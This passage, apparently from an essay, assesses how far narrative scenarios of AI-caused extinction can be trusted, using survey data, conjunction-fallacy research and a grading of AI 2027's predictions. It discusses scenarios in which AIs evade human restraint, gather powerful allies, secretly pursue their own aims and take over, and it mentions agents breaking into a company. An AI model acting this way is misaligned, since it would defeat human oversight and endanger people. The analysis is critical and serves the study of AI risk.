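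A modeller can at least keep the outcomes apart. The Sienickis split the total risk into two parts:

Existential risk = C × (1 − Q) + G

C is the probability of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes given such a catastrophe. G is the probability that humanity reaches a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, for example by slowly handing decisions over to machines.

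Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 10%, Q is 95% and G is 3%. Catastrophes then contribute 0.5 percentage points to a total risk of 3.5%, and the other six-sevenths comes from futures in which no great disaster happens. Measures that help people survive a disaster would raise Q but would not reduce G. Undheim's story on its own belongs mostly under G, while the climate combination and the monster scenario belong under C.

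### What 145 experts can show

Undheim's survey gives little support to the date in his scenarios. The 145 experts were strongly concerned about extinction by 2225 and beyond, but not by 2075. Undheim reports that they worried most about technology, particularly AI and biotechnology, and especially the two combined.

The two answers about dates are easy to reconcile. If extinction had a constant probability of 0.1% a year, the chance of it would be about 5% over the 50 years from 2025 to 2075 and about 18% over the 200 years to 2225. Someone could find the first number tolerable and the second alarming without expecting the annual risk to rise. Other respondents may have expected dangerous technology to arrive later, or assumed that the last survivors of a collapse would take generations to die out. The answers about dates don't show which of these reasons respondents had.

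The 145 respondents were not a random sample. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, small enough to detect a strong majority, but people who already worried about extinction were presumably more likely to take part in this one. Reading the summaries of the five stories may also have prompted some of the respondents' concern about AI and biotechnology.

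Even in a large survey, the results can depend on how the question is worded. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% probability to advanced AI causing extinction or an equally bad outcome. That difference is more than 13 points, while the margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 2 points. Because the questions combined extinction with equally bad outcomes, the answers also do not show how many researchers gave that probability to extinction alone.

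Undheim's survey, like the expert surveys Avin discusses, is mainly evidence of what people believed at the time. But its respondents did not accept 2075 as a date for the end of humanity, even though they had more reason than most people to take the project's stories seriously.

Their doubt fits one of Undheim and Ahmad's starting hypotheses, that events which could end humanity are "exceedingly rare, possibly inconceivable in the foreseeable future". After modelling all the combinations, Undheim and Ahmad say this might still be true. Extinction could be that rare even if collapse were fairly likely, because the fifth of humanity still alive in 2075 in their climate story would be more than a billion and a half people.

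## What narrative scenarios can and cannot show

Respondents to Undheim's survey read summaries of five disasters. The details in such stories can lead readers to raise their probability estimates when they should lower them, because a detail that makes a story easier to believe can also make it less likely to come true.

### Detail and probability

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman named Linda to 142 students. She was outspoken, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

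Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. To check, the researchers gave another group the statement that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% still rated the combination more likely. When a third group chose which statement to bet on for a hypothetical $10, 56% picked the combination. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still made the mistake.

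The researchers called this the conjunction fallacy and found a similar error in forecasts. In 1982 they asked 245 students about a flood in 1983. They put the other two questions in the table to 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw only one version of a question.

| Event alone | Average estimate | Event with a possible cause | Average estimate |
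|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

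Adding an invasion to the scenario more than tripled the analysts' probability estimate. Different people judged the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The separate groups also rule out the explanation that people read the shorter version as "suspension but no invasion". As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, those who saw only the suspension had no reason to read it that way.

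Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, and that this raises their estimate of both happening. For example, an invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, but the invasion itself was unlikely. Similarly, a reader may agree that AIs with rich and powerful allies would be hard to stop, and forget to ask how likely the AIs are to get such allies.

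People make this error less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. When asked for percentages, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 11% when respondents were asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, and also how many were over 55.

A reader can treat a scenario the same way. Suppose a story has six successive steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Out of 100 futures that begin like the present, the first step happens in 80 and the first two in 64. All six happen in only about 26, even though each step is likely given the ones before it.

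### Many routes to the same end

The usual reply is that a catastrophe doesn't need one particular story to come true. Suppose there are five independent routes to extinction, each with a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance of extinction is about 23%.

Tversky and Kahneman support this reply too. They warn that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome, such as the failure of a careful plan, that can happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who hears one story about extinction may therefore overestimate the chance that it will happen and underestimate the overall chance of extinction.

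Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of one route, provided every step is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Combining the probabilities of the different routes gives the chance of the ending, provided any one route is enough to cause it and each route's 5% is the chance that all its steps happen.

A critic can misuse the first calculation by including details that the ending doesn't depend on. Twenty steps at 90% each have only a 12% chance of all happening, but if the ending depends on just ten of them, the right figure is 35%. The quantum processors in Undheim's story are one such unnecessary detail.

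Someone defending an extinction scenario can overstate the total risk by treating routes as independent when they share a step. Suppose all five routes require people to lose control of AI, which has a 10% chance, and each route then has an independent 50% chance of causing extinction. Each route has a 5% chance overall, and the chance that at least one causes extinction is 9.7%. Treating the routes as fully independent would give 23%. Closing one route would lower the total only to 9.4%, while preventing the loss of control would close all five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that blocking one step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that claims about the total risk require a look at other routes and shared weaknesses.

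Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, warn readers not to get "too fixated on one particular narrative", and write that a longer book would have explored several. More stories would show that an AI could win in several ways. But they would all assume that somebody builds an AI that is far more capable than people and has aims that conflict with human survival, so they couldn't show that this first condition is likely. People who disagree about extinction mostly need to argue about that condition.

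### Anchors, familiar dangers and dates

Even a reader who does the arithmetic correctly may start from the wrong number. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a review of how governments use scenarios about AI and war, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) describe anchoring, in which a first estimate becomes the basis for all later ones. Anchoring is more likely when planners use a single scenario, but using several doesn't fully solve the problem, because planners often settle on one anyway. People frightened by a story also tend to confuse what could happen with what probably will.

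Most of this evidence comes from general research on judgement, not from tests on people who had read AI scenarios, so the size of the effect on such readers is unknown. The best defence of scenarios is that people without a written one still rely on an unstated assumption, usually that the future will resemble the past. Montgomery and Nelson think it is better to examine fictional scenarios deliberately than to let familiar ones shape a plan unnoticed.

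Writers also tend to choose dangers that they and their readers already have in mind. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was highly unlikely. Undheim and Ahmad based their choice of five disasters on commonly held assumptions, so they may have done the same. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, also finds much less published work on how the world might avoid an AI catastrophe than on how one might happen.

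Even a grid of possible futures doesn't remove this bias, because somebody has to choose among them. Kilian and colleagues used expert forecasts to reduce over 15 million combinations to four scenarios. As Convergence Analysis points out, these scenarios are only as reliable as the forecasts, so familiar assumptions can return at this stage.

Montgomery and Nelson suggest that writers make a "minimal rewrite of the future", changing as little as possible about known trends. They would exclude near-term breakthroughs in the scale of quantum computing and the assumption that a technological singularity is close. The rule helps identify assumptions that need a defence, but it is too strict to use as a ban. In 2020, a story in which hundreds of AI agents worked together to break into a company by 2026 would probably have seemed to violate the rule, yet OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face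 in July 2026.

Dates cause trouble because readers remember them better than the reasoning behind them. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and later called this "complete gibberish". The year in AI 2027's title is hard to change, but by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Still, dates make a story easier to check, and a writer who uses them has to leave enough time for each event to cause the next.

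### People who react, including to the story

A scenario writer, like a novelist, can make every safeguard fail. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses three objections that often appear in the media. One is the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", which, as its name suggests, rests on the chances people would have to step in.

The objection is strong when a scenario unfolds slowly. In Undheim's scenario, attempts to stop the AIs fail for 25 years. If the attempts had an independent 10% chance of success each year, the chance that they would fail in all 25 years would be about 7%.

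The reply is that attempts to restrain the AIs wouldn't be independent, because whatever defeated the first could defeat the rest. In the standard argument that Swoboda and colleagues summarise, a superintelligent AI could probably anticipate and counter whatever people tried. This is a good reason to expect late attempts to fail, but it doesn't explain why earlier ones would fail, when the AIs were still weaker than the people trying to restrain them. A writer has to explain those failures separately.

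People can also react to the scenario itself. Montgomery and Nelson cite an argument by Nancy Kanwisher that planning for the worst case can make other disasters more likely. Planners who expected a surprise attack put nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert and built a command system designed for speed, which raised the risk of an accidental launch.

Fiction has influenced presidents. Ronald Reagan asked about the security of nuclear command systems after watching *WarGames*, and the film *The Day After* made him more sensitive to the danger of nuclear war. *The Day After* wasn't the only influence, since he had also received a briefing on the Pentagon's war plan and already believed that Armageddon would be nuclear. Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. The spending may have been wise, but the example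 shows that a story can change policy without being accurate.

Some critics think stories about AI catastrophe are already doing harm. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such stories encourage nations to race and help technology companies attract investment. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the stories have increased investment, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success led to both the investment and the worry. They are right that investment and worry rising together doesn't show that one caused the other. But their point about investment doesn't settle whether a story about a race between the United States and China makes either government keener to win it.

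A warning can also prevent the disaster it describes. If governments read Undheim's story and broke up the alliances between AIs and their financiers, 2075 would look nothing like the scenario, and it would be hard to tell whether the scenario had been wrong from the start or had helped prevent the disaster.

### Whether a scenario can be tested

AI 2027 has had the most thorough test so far because it included numerical predictions for the near future. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, compares roughly the first nine months of the scenario with what happened.

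| AI 2027's prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading AI company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June | OpenAI did by October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was probably 0–2 months |

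AI Futures Project calculated a "pace of progress" for the numerical predictions, which measures how fast events moved compared with the scenario. The group put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's and later revised it to "more like 75%". It judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

The score depends heavily on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the group sensibly averaged across categories of prediction to stop that subject from dominating. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the individual predictions instead makes the scenario look considerably more accurate, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

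A scenario can also score low partly because its starting estimate was wrong, as happened in the category for how much AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project told a reader that its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because it didn't yet know about a METR study in which programmers took longer when they could use AI. By the end of the year, AI had only reached the level at which the scenario started. The group thinks the low score is "arguably" too harsh.

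The writers graded their own predictions, although they published the individual results for others to check. Some predictions were also too vague to grade. AI 2027 described models as "frequently" updated, for example, and one reader complained that the writers never said how often.

A fair test would also compare the scenario with ordinary forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for the same year. According to AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on the programming test by the end of the year, and the best AI scored 81%. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. The scenario's forecast for the programming test was also too high, but its revenue forecast was rather more accurate than theirs.

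If progress continued at 65% of the predicted rate, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. The revision usefully corrects the timetable but is little evidence of whether the story ends in extinction. AI 2027 has two endings, and humanity dies out in only one of them. Both endings share the same predictions for 2025, so the accuracy of those predictions cannot favour either ending.

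Good early results can still raise the estimated probability of the catastrophe somewhat, because they are evidence against slower futures. In this invented example, the results of 2025 are three times as likely in a fast future as in a slow one.

| Future | Probability before the results | Chance of results like these | Probability after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, then catastrophe | 10% | 60% | 17% |
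| Fast progress, and people keep control | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Slow progress | 60% | 20% | 33% |

The probability of the catastrophe rises from 10% to 17%, but the safe fast future is still three times as likely. Changing that ratio would require testing for something that differs between the two futures, such as whether AIs secretly pursue aims of their own. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can yet grade claims about alignment the way they grade test scores, and hoped that better methods for examining a model's internals would change this.

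Other long-range AI predictions are hard to grade for similar reasons. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an earlier essay of the same name that predicted general AI by 2027, rated three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction later.

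### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman objected only to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probability. They accepted that a scenario can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set limits on its probability.

A story can also expose a gap in a plan. In 2001, an exercise called Dark Winter had American policymakers respond to an imaginary smallpox attack. Montgomery and Nelson report that it revealed a lack of spare hospital capacity, conflicts between state and federal authorities, and a shortage of available policies. These findings were useful whatever the chance of a smallpox attack, because other epidemics would strain the same hospitals.

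A government can test a plan against several scenarios before committing to it. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its five AI futures partly for this purpose. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a grid that combines three possible speeds of AI progress with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Considering speed and safety together can change which future seems preferable. General AI in 20 years may seem better than general AI in five when speed is considered alone, but if safety turned out to be easy, the benefits might make the earlier date better.

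One study of European competition law left out the combined effects of its five factors because the factors made 486 combinations, too many to examine one by one.

Scenario planning still requires probabilities, because few plans work in every future and a government must eventually decide which futures deserve more weight. Forecasts about AI are a weak basis for that decision. According to one analysis, predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. But scenarios can at least help a government identify which forecasts would change its decision. In Undheim's story, for example, the value of tools for detecting an AI's aims depends on whether the financiers knew the technology was dangerous. An estimate of how often investors knowingly back dangerous technology would therefore be more useful than another estimate of when general AI will arrive.

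### Six checks, applied to "Runaway AI by 2075"

| Check | The Stanford story |
|---|---|
| Is it clear which steps the ending needs? | Partly. Undheim says that the AIs' allies made the runaway possible, but he doesn't separate essential steps from scenery such as the quantum processors. |
| Does each large departure from present trends have a cause? | No. The changes around 2050 are "unforeseen". |
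| Do capable people resist, and is there a reason they lose? | People resist for 25 years, but the story gives no reason for their failure. |
| Does the writer consider another ending? | No. |
| Could early events count against it? | Only to a limited extent. General AI in the 2030s would contradict it, but its first specific milestone is in 2045. |
| Could it change a plan? | Yes. It draws attention to who pays for AI and what they want from it. |

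Undheim himself sets a similar standard in *In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks*, concluding that scenario projects need more openness about their methods and an underlying theory of how change cascades. The 19 indicators in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* don't provide that theory, because Undheim and Ahmad assumed the interactions instead of estimating them.

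The story does best on the last check, so Undheim could improve it there by writing a second version in which the AIs' largest financier withdraws in 2055. If the AIs still became unstoppable, the alliance would not have been essential, and the story would need another explanation for the runaway. If they failed, governments would have a reason to find out who could cut off an AI project's funding and how late they could do it.
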